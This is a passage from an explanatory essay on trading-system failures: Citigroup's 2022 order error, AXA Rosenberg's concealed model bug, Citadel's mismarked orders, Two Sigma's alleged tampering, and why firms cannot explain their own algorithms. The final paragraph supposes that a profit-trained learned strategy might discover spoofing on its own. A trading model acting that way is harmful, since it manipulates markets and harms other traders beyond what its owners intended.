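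Her point about attention only partly fits the Citigroup case, because the electronic execution desk was busy and had plenty of alarms. A closer comparison is the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators there had faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion. Citigroup's desk received slightly more than that in six seconds. Unlike the refinery's operators, the desk didn't need to deal with each alarm separately, because one phone call to the trader would have been enough.

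Neither notice includes the number of these alerts the desk saw on an ordinary day. Ignoring them was a reasonable habit with serious consequences if large orders set them off all the time, but it is harder to excuse if 284 at once was unprecedented. The FCA blames the firm mainly for its arrangements, including the understaffing.

Alert overload also occurs outside trading. In August 2026 the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) fined the London branch of Citibank, another Citigroup company, about £4.7 million for sanctions breaches, most of them in 2022. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) says that a surge in sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine significantly strained the bank's handling of alerts, and that delays in reviewing them appear to have contributed to the breaches.

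### What Citigroup already knew

The electronic execution desk had missed an important alert before. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. The desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no limit on the price. It noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction had ended, so Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without selling any. Its purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

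The monitoring system had not linked the two orders or ranked its alerts by size, so the desk worked through the alerts in sequence. The trader hadn't told the desk that the orders belonged together. Citigroup's own review concluded that it needed to rank alerts by value and urgency. By 2022 the system showed that the 284 alerts had a common source, but that information was useful only to someone looking for a pattern.

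Citigroup faced Bainbridge's question about failed alarms in May 2021, when its order router began sending duplicate child orders at about 600 a second. It generated 1,066,493 of them before staff cancelled the parent order by hand. Four months earlier, Citigroup had asked its programmers to turn off a redundant check, and a software bug had also turned off the router's control on duplicate orders. The monitoring teams saw no alert because that control was supposed to produce it. The exchange spotted the problem and told Citigroup.

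Internal auditors had also warned of something close to the 2022 failure. In August 2020 they reported that nobody in the European business was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE and another system. They warned that mistaken orders could "cause market disruption". That audit covered other desks, but in November they examined Delta One. They tested 31 controls, 28 of them manual, and judged only 61% effective. Around the world, the desks also relied on 87 spreadsheets and similar homemade tools for work such as pricing and recording trades.

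The PRA criticized weaknesses in Citigroup's controls every year from 2018 to 2021, and again in January 2022. In 2020 it wrote to the firms it regulated about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against that letter, found weaknesses on all 11 points, and planned 59 improvements.

The repeated warnings stand out in hindsight, but the PRA's notice shows that Citigroup's managers also had reassuring reports. The firm fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors found during those four years, and an outside consultant and its internal auditors confirmed some of the repairs. Another audit, in November 2020, concluded that the automated pre-trade checks and the monitoring of their alerts worked well in the electronic execution business.

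Managers also seem not to have known that Citigroup's London version of PTE lacked a control that the New York version had. Since May 2013, the New York version had had a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022. Nobody had extended this block to London, and the notices don't explain why. Audits and supervisory letters had warned that controls were weak, but the notices don't report that anyone noticed this specific gap before the accident.

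London had a second hard block that would have cancelled the whole order, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. It rejected any such order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume. Orders that went through the algorithms, as this one did, faced only a soft block at 30%.

Citigroup's tests were unlikely to reveal such gaps. After the accident, the PRA required the firm to appoint reviewers, who found that it had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. Separate tests could show that a soft block in PTE produced a warning a trader could override, and that CitiSmart handled the orders it received, but not what happened if a trader overrode every warning on an enormous basket. A tester who typed an absurd number into PTE and followed it through every system up to the market would probably have found the problem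 quickly. Knight's self-assessment had a similar weakness because it checked the firm's controls one by one.

### What changed afterwards

Citigroup made the most important repairs within eleven days. On 5 May it cut the hard limit on each order in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. It also tightened a control it had loosened during the pandemic, which suspended orders after large price movements. On 13 May it introduced a $4 billion hard block on whole baskets in London and extended the 95% volume block to orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. The notices don't mention a new design for the pop-up.

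The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. The PRA's case was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined a sister company €12,975,000 (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Markets Media reports that the sister company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it. The three fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss, at the exchange rates in Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*.

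Citigroup told reporters that the matter "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". That is accurate, but it omits that the person who made the error also identified it.

The accident also led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, and national supervisors to carry out a wider check of trading firms in 2024, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices differed and were "not always robust". In the UK, Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the FCA's 2025 review of trading firms found some had not clearly defined who owned their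 controls.

ESMA (2026) followed with a non-binding briefing for supervisors. The briefing recommends that traders be required to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details, and that several soft blocks at once alert the people monitoring trades.

Making the trader enter the details again might not have prevented the mistake, because a trader who had confused the two boxes could have typed 58 million into the wrong one twice. Asking for the basket's total value in dollars would have been a better test, since PTE could have compared the answer with its own figure and blocked the order if the two didn't match. The proposed alert to monitors would have gone to the electronic execution desk, which already had 284 alerts that it wasn't acting on.

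Citigroup expected to finish its remaining repairs by the end of 2025. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Citi Forced To Inject Capital After Underestimating Risky Assets By $35 Billion* (2026) reported a different error at Citigroup's British securities unit, which had used an unauthorized internal model to calculate its risky assets.

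## How can a firm run a faulty model for years?

Knight's staff noticed the unwanted trades soon after the market opened, and Citigroup's trader found the mistaken order in about 15 minutes. In both cases, trades worth more than a billion dollars were made within minutes. A faulty model that loses a little money each month gives no such signal. AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager in Orinda, California, ran one for more than two years before anyone there found the error. Citadel Securities, one of the largest US brokers, mislabeled some of its orders for at least five years.

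### Decimals and percentages

AXA Rosenberg chose shares for its clients with a computer model that worked largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the model had three parts. The Alpha Model evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated the risks of holding their shares, including "common factor" risks shared by many companies in the same industry or country. The Optimizer balanced the results of the other two and recommended a portfolio for each client.

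In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the Optimizer. Some parts of the Risk Model sent figures as percentages and others sent decimals. The Optimizer had to convert the decimals to percentages before it could compare the figures, but a mistake in the code prevented the conversion.

If two risks are both 4%, but one arrives as 4 and the other as 0.04, the second looks a hundred times smaller unless it is converted. If the second is the risk of holding too many oil companies, and the Alpha Model rates oil companies highly, the Optimizer will put too much money into them because the risk it calculates is close to zero. The lawyer Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, infers that some factors did get a hundredth of their intended weight. The SEC gives no figure, but says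 that the error "effectively eliminated" one of the model's key components for managing risk.

Nobody independently checked the two programmers' code. The firm ran simulations before it introduced the new Risk Model, but these didn't reveal the error. The SEC doesn't describe the simulations. Perhaps the resulting portfolios looked reasonable, since a portfolio with too many oil companies can still look like an ordinary list of shares.

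### Four hundred years of returns

A firm can run a faulty investment model for years because sound models lose money too, and a small extra loss caused by a fault is hard to tell from bad luck.

A model with a volatility of 10% a year has a return within 10 percentage points of its long-run average in about two years out of three. Suppose a bug costs the model 1% a year. To find the bug from returns alone, the firm has to compare the model's average return with what the model would have earned without the bug. Averaging over more years reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the average, is the yearly volatility divided by the square root of the number of years.

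Statisticians often ask for a gap of two standard errors, because luck alone produces one that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. The 1% loss reaches that threshold when

2 × 10% / √n = 1%

which makes √n equal to 20 and n equal to 400.

| Years of returns | Standard error | Yearly loss needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% |
| 25 | 2% | 4% |
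| 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 400 | 0.5% | 1% |

After 400 years the firm would still have only a 50% chance of catching the bug, because half the time good luck would reduce the measured loss below the threshold. A 98% chance would take 1,600 years. Using daily returns doesn't help. The loss on a single day would be about 0.004%, while the model's value would typically move by 0.63%, and the calculation again comes to 400 years. These estimates also assume that the firm knows what the model would have earned without the bug, which it usually doesn't.

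Comparing the model with a benchmark, such as a share index, removes much of the luck, because market-wide rises and falls affect both. If the model's return typically differs from the benchmark's by 4 percentage points a year, the wait falls from 400 years to 64, which is still longer than most investment firms last.

AXA Rosenberg's loss was smaller than the one in this example. Pittman cites an estimate that the error cost 0.22% over two and a half years, or about 0.09% a year. With the same 4-point difference from the benchmark, that loss would take about 8,000 years to stand out. Some portfolios lost more than this average, but even a loss ten times as big would take about 80 years.

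The error was even harder to detect because it affected the model during the financial crisis. Pittman cites a November 2010 count in which a sample of 137 quantitative share funds had lost 24% since October 2007, while the S&P 500 had fallen 20%. So AXA Rosenberg's clients were unhappy when the clients of many similar firms were too. After learning of the error, one institution that had hired the firm said it was "very difficult to tell whether there was any impact".

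Clients complained that their portfolios held too much of certain industries. This was more useful evidence than poor returns because anyone can check it on any day from a list of holdings, without waiting for luck to average out. The complaints led a team in London to start testing the model by early 2009.

A colleague in California was the first to find the error, in June 2009, while comparing another new version of the Risk Model with the existing one. Such a comparison works quickly because both versions can process the same data, so differences in their results come from the models rather than the market. The firm had a second version only because it was planning an upgrade, and without it the error might have lasted much longer.

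### Nine months of silence

The employee presented the error to a small group in late June and argued for fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, overruled him, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). Rosenberg had written the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the company. He said the correction should wait for the new Risk Model and told the group to keep quiet. When the employee asked whether to inform the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no.

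The London team reported to the same investment officer. It spent the summer looking for an error that some of its colleagues already knew about, and it discussed its findings with the employee who had discovered the error. In early September, when the team was close to finding the error, some of the California staff admitted it existed.

| Period | Who knew | The error |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 to June 2009 | Nobody | Active |
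| Late June to early September 2009 | Rosenberg and a few research staff | Active |
| September to late November 2009 | Also the London team and some senior officers | Fixed in stages by early November |
| Late November 2009 to 15 April 2010 | Also the chief executive and, from 31 March, the SEC | Fixed, but clients did not know |

In July the firm told one client that market volatility had caused poor results. In August it told another, a mutual fund company, that the common factor controls were working. The SEC doesn't say whether the people who said this knew the answers were wrong.

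On 24 September the firm's investment committee approved the change that fixed the error, but some members didn't know there was an error. At a board meeting in early October, a director asked about the model's poor performance. Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in it.

A member of the research staff finally told the chief executive in late November. The firm investigated from late December to mid-March and took legal advice on what it had to disclose. It told the SEC on 31 March 2010, at the end of the first day of an inspection, and its clients two weeks later. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* reports that the firm acknowledged in its letter to clients that staff had not reported the error in a "complete and timely manner".

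The firm already had a policy requiring staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any breakdown of risk controls that caused a loss of $25,000. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, later put the losses at $216,806,864, more than 8,000 times that threshold, spread over 608 of the 1,421 client portfolios.

The firm repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The SEC's (2011) announcement of his settlement misleadingly linked the full $217 million to the late disclosure. Cornerstone counted every month in which the error affected an account, and about 26 of those months came before anyone knew of it. If the losses had built up evenly, some 85% to 90% of them would have come before Rosenberg had anything to conceal. They surely didn't build up evenly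 during a financial crisis, but clients probably lost much more before the error was discovered than while it was concealed.

### Was it a loss of understanding or misconduct?

Nobody knew about the error until June 2009. After that, some of the staff knew but did not pass it on, and Rosenberg, who had the authority to order a correction, put it off. Once the chief executive knew, the firm took more than four months to tell its clients.

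For the first two years, the firm did not understand what its own software was doing. It told clients that its model controlled industry risk, and it mistakenly believed this was true. It had been careless about checking the code, but nobody was hiding anything.

The SEC has a good case for calling what followed misconduct. Rosenberg explicitly told people to keep quiet, in breach of the firm's written policy, while clients were asking about a problem the error had helped to cause. At least one senior executive thought at the time that this was wrong. According to the SEC (2012), he played a limited part in the concealment but urged that the chief executive be told. The agency took no action against him, partly because he later helped its investigation.

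Pittman makes the best available case for the other side. He points out that errors are routine in quantitative models and that firms correct them all the time. He reads the California dispute as a disagreement about when to fix the error, which was an investment decision, and adds that Rosenberg was one of the industry's most respected experts on risk. Pittman argues that the SEC's orders contain no evidence that waiting a few months was unreasonable or that anyone else would have decided differently. He also objects that the compensation covered the whole life of the error, although most of the violations concerned what the firm did after finding it. Pittman's former law firm had represented AXA Rosenberg, and he had worked for the company, though not for its founder.

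His argument about timing has merit. Changing the model would have meant trading in many portfolios at once, and a hurried correction can introduce a new fault, as Knight's rollback did. But it doesn't justify the silence, since Rosenberg could have told the chief investment officer about the error and still recommended waiting until the autumn. Pittman cites an article in which Larcker and Tayan, apparently relying on people who knew the events, say that Rosenberg did tell him. The SEC, however, found that Rosenberg ordered staff to keep quiet about the error.

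Rosenberg knew what caused the error but hadn't measured its size, so the delay is also hard to defend as an expert judgment. The SEC says that he neither carried out nor ordered any analysis of what the error was costing. In its case against the firm, it says the research staff did "rudimentary and limited analyses". So when Rosenberg told the board that he wasn't aware of significant mistakes, he may have been relying on a technicality to avoid lying, or he may have convinced himself that the error was small.

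The concealment was therefore misconduct, and it also meant that understanding was lost further. A handful of people in California could explain the error, but the principals, namely the board, the chief executive and the clients, could not. In one respect the principals were worse off than before June, because they now received wrong answers when they asked the right questions.

Only Rosenberg and a small circle of trusted staff, the "micro group", had full access to the model's code, and none of them had compliance duties. This arrangement made it easier both to miss the mistake and to keep quiet about it. Few people outside the group could have found the mistake in 2007 by reading the code, and in 2009 they had to reconstruct it from the model's behavior. Pittman says that such independent research groups are common at quantitative firms.

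The SEC's remedies dealt with both problems. The firm had to set up an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, which might have helped the employee who found the error but would not have helped between 2007 and 2009, when nobody knew about it. The firm also had to hire a consultant to review how it documented errors and kept old versions of its code.

### An error that cost the firm nothing

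Citadel Securities is a purer case of ignorance. US brokers must mark each sale of shares as long if the seller owns them and short if it doesn't. Regulators use the marks to police abusive short selling (Barnes, *Coding error triggers US$7 million fine for Citadel*). The SEC (2023) found that Citadel marked sales incorrectly from September 2015 to September 2020, with the number of errors estimated in the millions.

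The error came from a feature built for clients' convenience. When a client wanted to buy a large number of shares, Citadel often bought them in the market through a series of smaller orders and passed each batch to the client immediately at the same price. Some clients asked for a single report later in the day instead of one for every batch, so Citadel programmed its system to hold back the reports. By mistake, the system also held back the client's half of each trade from the program that calculated how many shares Citadel owned.

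Suppose Citadel starts with no shares in a company, buys 1,000 in the market and passes all of them to the client. It again owns none, but its program counts the purchase without the transfer and shows 1,000. If another part of the firm sells 200 shares while the count is wrong, the program marks the sale as long when it is really short. When the client is selling, the program can instead mark a long sale as short. Suppose Citadel owns 500 shares, sells 1,000 in the market for the client and takes the client's 1,000 in return. It still owns 500, but the program shows a short position of 500 and marks its next sale as short.

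The wrong figures lasted for minutes or sometimes hours, until the report went out. They changed an order's mark only when Citadel's holding was close enough to zero for the difference to matter, which was true of a small fraction of its orders. But by May 2023 the firm was handling about 22% of all US share trading, and a small fraction of that volume can easily be millions of orders.

Citadel could not have detected this error from its profit and loss. The SEC found that the error brought the firm no benefit and did not affect how it handled clients' orders. Citadel had other checks that should have been better at catching it. The firm had to review the logic of its order-marking system every year, and two automated tools, one running during the day and one at the end of the day, compared the marks with a separately calculated position.

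The SEC doesn't explain why these checks failed. The delayed trades may have arrived by evening, so a comparison made then would have shown matching final positions, but that doesn't explain why the tool that ran during the day missed the error. Citadel's staff eventually found the error in an internal compliance review and corrected it three business days later. By then the firm had also given regulators trading data that contained the wrong marks.

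Nobody at Citadel seems to have hidden anything, and the SEC calls the mismarking inadvertent. But it still found that Citadel had "willfully" broken the rule, the same word it used about AXA Rosenberg. In this area of US law, a firm acts willfully if it knows what it is doing, even if it doesn't know that it is breaking a rule. Because the word covers both ignorance and dishonesty, a reader who wants to tell them apart has to look at who knew what and when.

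Five years of ignorance is arguably still a kind of misconduct, since Citadel had a legal duty to mark its orders correctly and the resources to check them. The $7 million penalty reflects that duty. But managers who believe their checks work are in a different position from managers who have heard that they don't.

### A weakness that staff had already found

Managers at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, were closer to that second position. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that employees had recognized weaknesses in the firm's controls over its investment models by March 2019. These included weak controls over who could change the models' parameters, the adjustable numbers that govern their forecasts. The firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. It paid $90 million in penalties.

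The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, a researcher named Jian Wu used the gap to secretly change at least fourteen models that he had created or helped to create. Two Sigma thought that each model made its own forecasts of share prices, but after the alleged changes the models largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

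Copying can do harm even when the original forecasts are good. If a firm weights ten independent models equally and one starts to copy another, the firm has only nine independent forecasts and counts one of them twice. It then buys more of the copied model's picks than it meant to, and its bets are less varied than it believes.

This sort of tampering would be especially hard to detect from results, because a copy of a successful model will usually look successful. Some Two Sigma funds gained from the changes, but others lost, and the SEC puts the harm to their clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid. Unexpected gains are also a sign that software isn't doing what the firm intended, but clients rarely complain about them.

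Wu also faces criminal fraud charges. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and changed them after the firm had approved them. Prosecutors say he received about $23 million in inflated pay for the year, and made further changes to conceal the scheme when the firm began to uncover it. Two Sigma fired him in 2024. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025, and the charges remain allegations.

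If the allegations are true, Wu understood his models and deceived his employer about them, so his part was misconduct. The firm's part is more debatable. Two Sigma had lost track of what at least fourteen of its models were doing, but it had been deliberately deceived, which is a reasonable excuse for not noticing at once. One could also argue in its defense that every large firm has known weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed, and that the ones nobody exploits never appear in an SEC order. Unrestricted access to the parameters might have looked like a modest risk in 2019, particularly at a firm that trusted its researchers and wanted them to work quickly.

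That defense weakens with each year of delay. Wu's alleged changes began about 32 months after employees had recognized the problem. Two Sigma had ample time to restrict access, or at least to have a second person approve each change, and neither step required understanding any of the fourteen models.

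## How do firms come to run strategies their own managers cannot explain?

Barr Rosenberg deliberately withheld information from his chief executive, and prosecutors say Jian Wu deceived Two Sigma. But a firm can stop understanding its strategies without anyone deceiving it. Staff leave, departments divide up the work, teams guard their ideas, managers buy software from outside, and competition leaves little time for writing things down. These are all normal in a well-run business, which makes them hard to give up.

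Researchers who have studied trading firms from the inside often write about ignorance, meaning a lack of knowledge rather than stupidity. Economists and psychologists tend to trace what people in markets don't know to the limits of the individual mind, according to the abstract of *The distribution of ignorance on financial markets*, by the anthropologist Daniel Souleles (Copenhagen Business School, *New Algo-Finance article by Daniel Souleles*, 2019). "Distribution" is a helpful word because the answers to every question about an algorithm may be spread among a firm's employees, with no manager able to answer more than a few.

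### The programmer who left

The programmer who wrote the 50-millisecond rule at Alder, the invented broker, left years ago. The router kept working, so nobody had a reason to ask what he knew. His code shows what the rule does, but not why he chose 50 milliseconds rather than 80 or which other programs he expected to rely on the rule.

Ordinary staff turnover makes it common for firms to run strategies their managers cannot explain. Suppose 15% of a firm's programmers leave each year. The chance that the author of a piece of code is still there after *n* years is 0.85 to the power *n*, which is 52% after four years and 23% after nine. Knight's old function had been out of use for nine years when it restarted. Explaining a fault often takes more than one person's memory. If a second programmer changed the code two years after it was written, the chance that both are still at the firm in the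 ninth year is about 7%.

Deleting old code would help, but an engineer who doesn't know what a function is for can't be sure that nothing depends on it. Leaving it alone causes no immediate problems, so a cautious firm can accumulate rules that nobody dares to remove.

Faults are also harder to recognize when nobody knows what the programmer intended. Min and Borch cite the sociologist Robert Seyfert's research on trading firms' concerns with debugging, which means finding and removing errors in code. A bug is a difference between what a program does and what somebody meant it to do. Changing Alder's 50 milliseconds to 500 would fix a bug if the programmer had meant to type 500, but would introduce one if he chose 50 deliberately. The engineer can't tell which by reading the code, because it is identical in both cases.

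### Three people and one algorithm

A firm may have no one who understands a whole algorithm, even when its author still works there. *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* (Borch, 2022) describes how firms usually produce a written strategy. A trader studies the market and defines the idea, and a team of programmers turns it into code. From the start, the trader knows why the strategy should make money and the programmers know what the software does. Compliance staff, who may have done neither job, have to judge whether the strategy is legal.

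Suppose one of Alder's algorithms offers to buy 500 shares at $20.00, cancels the order 40 milliseconds later, offers $20.01 instead, and does this thousands of times a day. The trader thinks the algorithm is keeping the firm's price up to date. The programmer knows that it cancels whenever any of its inputs changes, including two that the trader has forgotten. The compliance officer notices that the pattern looks like spoofing. *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* (Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert, 2016) describes the offense of spoofing as placing orders and cancelling them before they trade, but after they have had time to change other traders' expectations.

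Spoofing differs from honest repricing mainly in intent, which the order records don't show. So the compliance officer asks the trader, who gives an honest answer that leaves out the two forgotten inputs. All three people are right about the part they know, but the firm still can't be sure why its algorithm cancels so many orders.

According to Min and Borch, Lenglet has studied such conflicts between different conceptions of algorithms inside one organization. Lange and colleagues add that the rise of algorithmic trading brought power struggles within firms, involving IT staff and financial engineers (quants). Such rivalry probably makes the division of knowledge worse, because an employee whose standing depends on being the only person who understands a system has little reason to explain it to anyone else.

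Lange and colleagues also ask how a person can accept responsibility for what software does on their behalf in a place they can't enter. Citing the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, they write that people in high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of fully automated trading, often lose control of their own tools.

### Teams that keep secrets

A trading strategy is valuable only while competitors don't have it, and an employee who leaves can take it along. Firms therefore have good reason to limit what each person sees, as AXA Rosenberg did when it let only a small circle read its model's code. Many also divide their traders into teams. Borch reports that sociological studies have found firms where teams compete with each other and managers struggle to keep track of which algorithms the teams are developing and how those algorithms interact.

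The title of Lange's (2016) ethnographic study of high-frequency trading, *Organizational Ignorance*, attributes the ignorance to the organization rather than to its individual members, which seems right. Secrecy between teams can serve the principal's interests because it limits how much a departing trader can take away, and separate results show which team is worth its pay. But it may also leave nobody able to see what the strategies do in combination.

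Suppose one of Alder's teams has an algorithm that predicts a share's price will rise, and another team has one that predicts it will fall. The first buys 1,000 shares on an exchange at $20.02, and the second happens to be the seller. The price rises to $20.05. The first team records a gain of $30 and the second a loss of $30, and Alder pays the exchange a fee of, say, 0.3 cents a share on each side. The firm has lost $6 and its position hasn't changed. A thousand such trades a day would cost Alder about $1.5 million a year. Borch notes that such trades can also be illegal.

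When two teams at Alder trade with each other, each team's records show an ordinary purchase or sale. A manager who can see both accounts could find the problem by looking for trades with Alder on both sides, without learning either team's strategy. So keeping strategies secret needn't prevent managers from describing what the firm's algorithms are doing. Predicting what the algorithms will do together is much harder, because that requires knowing both strategies.

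Secrecy also hinders researchers. In a later article, *On studying algorithms ethnographically*, Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert call trading algorithms "objects of ignorance" and argue that they are difficult for both practitioners and ethnographers. An ethnographer inside a secretive firm faces many of the same barriers as its managers. Fieldwork is therefore good evidence that these barriers exist, but weaker evidence of how much the people behind them understand.

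### Software from outside

A firm that buys its trading software may never have been able to explain how it works. The vendor keeps its code secret for the same reason a trading team does, so the customer gets only a manual, a contract and a support number.

The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey the Bank of England carried out with the FCA and published in October 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% said this of systems from other companies. For those external systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

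Firms rated each system's materiality, meaning its potential effect on the business. The share of outside systems is growing fastest among those with the highest ratings, where mistakes would matter most.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Outside share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Outside share of high-materiality systems | no figure | 35% | 53% |

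High-materiality systems are a small part of the total, about 7% in 2026, but their number has grown since 2024.

In the earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 34% of firms said they had a "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they had only a partial understanding. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to firms' use of models from other companies. The two surveys can't show whether understanding has improved since, because they reported the answers differently and had different respondents. The first had 118 responses. The second had 196, of which 105 covered the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

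Both surveys cover banks and insurers as well as investment firms, and all uses of AI, not just trading. The firms also assessed themselves. Alder's head trader, her colleague and the engineer would all have claimed deep knowledge of the router, but each would have meant something different by it. The gap between 77% and 24% is more informative than either number, because firms that overrated themselves on one question probably did so on the other.

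A firm can have good reason to buy software. A vendor with two hundred customers has probably met more faults than one firm's programmers ever would, so its product may fail less often than anything the firm could write. But when it does fail, the customer can't open the code to see why. The customer also remains responsible, and Wraight notes that regulated firms must still do their own due diligence and contingency planning for outside systems. That is evidently hard, since 54% of respondents said they had difficulty applying their usual model-risk rules to vendors' models.

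### What two weeks of documentation costs

High-frequency firms compete for thousandths of a second. In an example from Lange and colleagues, a price change on the NYSE takes about 13 milliseconds to affect the price of a related futures contract in Chicago. A firm with a better connection can typically react in about 8 milliseconds and make a small profit on the difference. Its advantage lasts until rivals get the same technology, so firms have to keep upgrading.

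Trading ideas can lose their value. One simple strategy is to buy a security when buy orders for it pile up, then sell once the price has risen. Min and Borch, citing MacKenzie, say this strategy may no longer be widely profitable because it is so simple. If rivals copy the simplest ideas first, competition tends to push firms away from the strategies that managers could most easily understand.

It also discourages them from explaining the strategies they do use. Suppose a new strategy earns $50,000 a week at first, and its profits halve every ten weeks as competitors catch on. Over its whole life it will earn

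50,000 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ $721,000

If the developer spends two weeks documenting a strategy before launch, rivals catch up and the firm loses the two most profitable weeks, worth about $93,000, or 13% of everything the strategy would have earned. Documenting the strategy after launch doesn't avoid this cost if the developer could have spent those two weeks on another strategy just as good.

These numbers are invented, but they show why sensible people skip the work. The $93,000 comes out of this year's profit, and perhaps the developer's bonus, while the benefit goes to a colleague several years later, when the developer may work elsewhere.

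Documentation can still be worthwhile for the firm as a whole. For twenty such strategies, it would cost about $1.9 million, which would be justified if it lowered the chance of a loss like Knight's by just 0.4 percentage points. But managers can easily see the lost profit and have no way to measure such a small change in risk.

### A rule that nobody wrote

In most of these cases, somebody once had an explanation. A learned strategy may never have had one.

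A trader might write a rule to buy 100 shares whenever buy orders outnumber sell orders by three to one, and to sell them five seconds later. She reasons that so many waiting buyers will probably push the price up. She may be wrong, but a manager can ask her to explain her reasoning and challenge it.

To produce a learned strategy, people choose the type of model, select and clean the data, and decide what the model should predict, such as the price five seconds from now. A training program then sets the model's adjustable numbers to more or less arbitrary values and compares the model's predictions with actual prices. It changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process perhaps millions of times. Nobody chooses a ratio of three to one, and if the finished model buys in roughly those conditions, that is because the numbers that produced this behavior fitted past prices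 best.

A learned model can be simpler than a set of rules written by people. A model with two inputs could fit on an index card, while ten thousand interacting rules can baffle everyone at the firm. But learned models are often complicated. The most common type in the 2024 survey, with 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A single tree is easy to read, but hardly anyone can follow several hundred at once. Borch writes that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation, can be so complex that even their developers can't work out why they make specific investment decisions.

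Firms do try to explain such models. In the 2024 survey, 81% of those using AI had some method for it, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model uses two signals, a surplus of orders to buy a share and a rise in a related futures price, and predicts these changes in the share's price:

| Signals present | Predicted rise |
|---|---|
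| Neither | 0 cents |
| Surplus of buy orders only | 0.2 cents |
| Futures rise only | 0.1 cents |
| Both | 0.9 cents |

When both signals are present, the method calculates how much each adds to the prediction when it is counted first and when it is counted second, then averages the two amounts. The surplus of buy orders adds 0.2 cents if counted first and 0.8 if counted second, so its Shapley value is 0.5 cents. The futures rise adds 0.1 cents if counted first and 0.7 if counted second, so its value is 0.4 cents. The two values add up to the full prediction of 0.9 cents.

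A manager now knows that both signals mattered, and that the surplus mattered slightly more. But the two values don't show the most interesting fact in the table, that 0.6 of the 0.9 cents appears only when both signals occur together. Nor do they show why that combination should raise the price, or whether it will still do so next month. The calculation also grows rapidly with the number of signals. Thirty signals have more than a billion possible combinations, so in practice software has to estimate the values or take shortcuts.

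### What changes for the principal

In *Technology in Society*, Borch uses 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading to compare written and learned strategies. He looks at two problems. One is knowledge risk, the harm that can come from using certain knowledge or lacking it. The other is the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates decisions to a person who knows more and may want something different.

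Borch finds that some forms of machine learning change the knowledge risks, particularly when market conditions shift dramatically. Knowing why a rule works helps a firm see in advance when it will stop working. Suppose a share tends to rise at 3:50 each afternoon because a large fund buys it then. A trader who knows about the fund will switch off her strategy when she reads that the fund has closed. A machine-learning strategy may have found the same pattern in the prices without any data about the fund, so it will go on buying at 3:50, and its owners will learn that something has changed when they start losing money.

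The principal's position also gets harder, which Borch's 2022 essay explains with the case of Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings. Leeson made unauthorized bets in the hope of a bonus, then took ever greater risks to cover his losses, destroying the bank in 1995. Principals can deal with such people by tying pay to the results they want, writing clearer contracts, or specifying a task so precisely that any departure is easy to spot.

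These methods, such as threatening to cut a bonus, still work on the people who write a strategy, but they have no effect on the software itself. Borch warns that a learned strategy could in principle make money in unethical or illegal ways that its developers never intended, though his essay gives no example of one that did. A system trained only to maximize profit might learn to place and cancel orders as a spoofer does because this was profitable in the past. The firm would have to anticipate this problem and design the training or the controls to prevent it.

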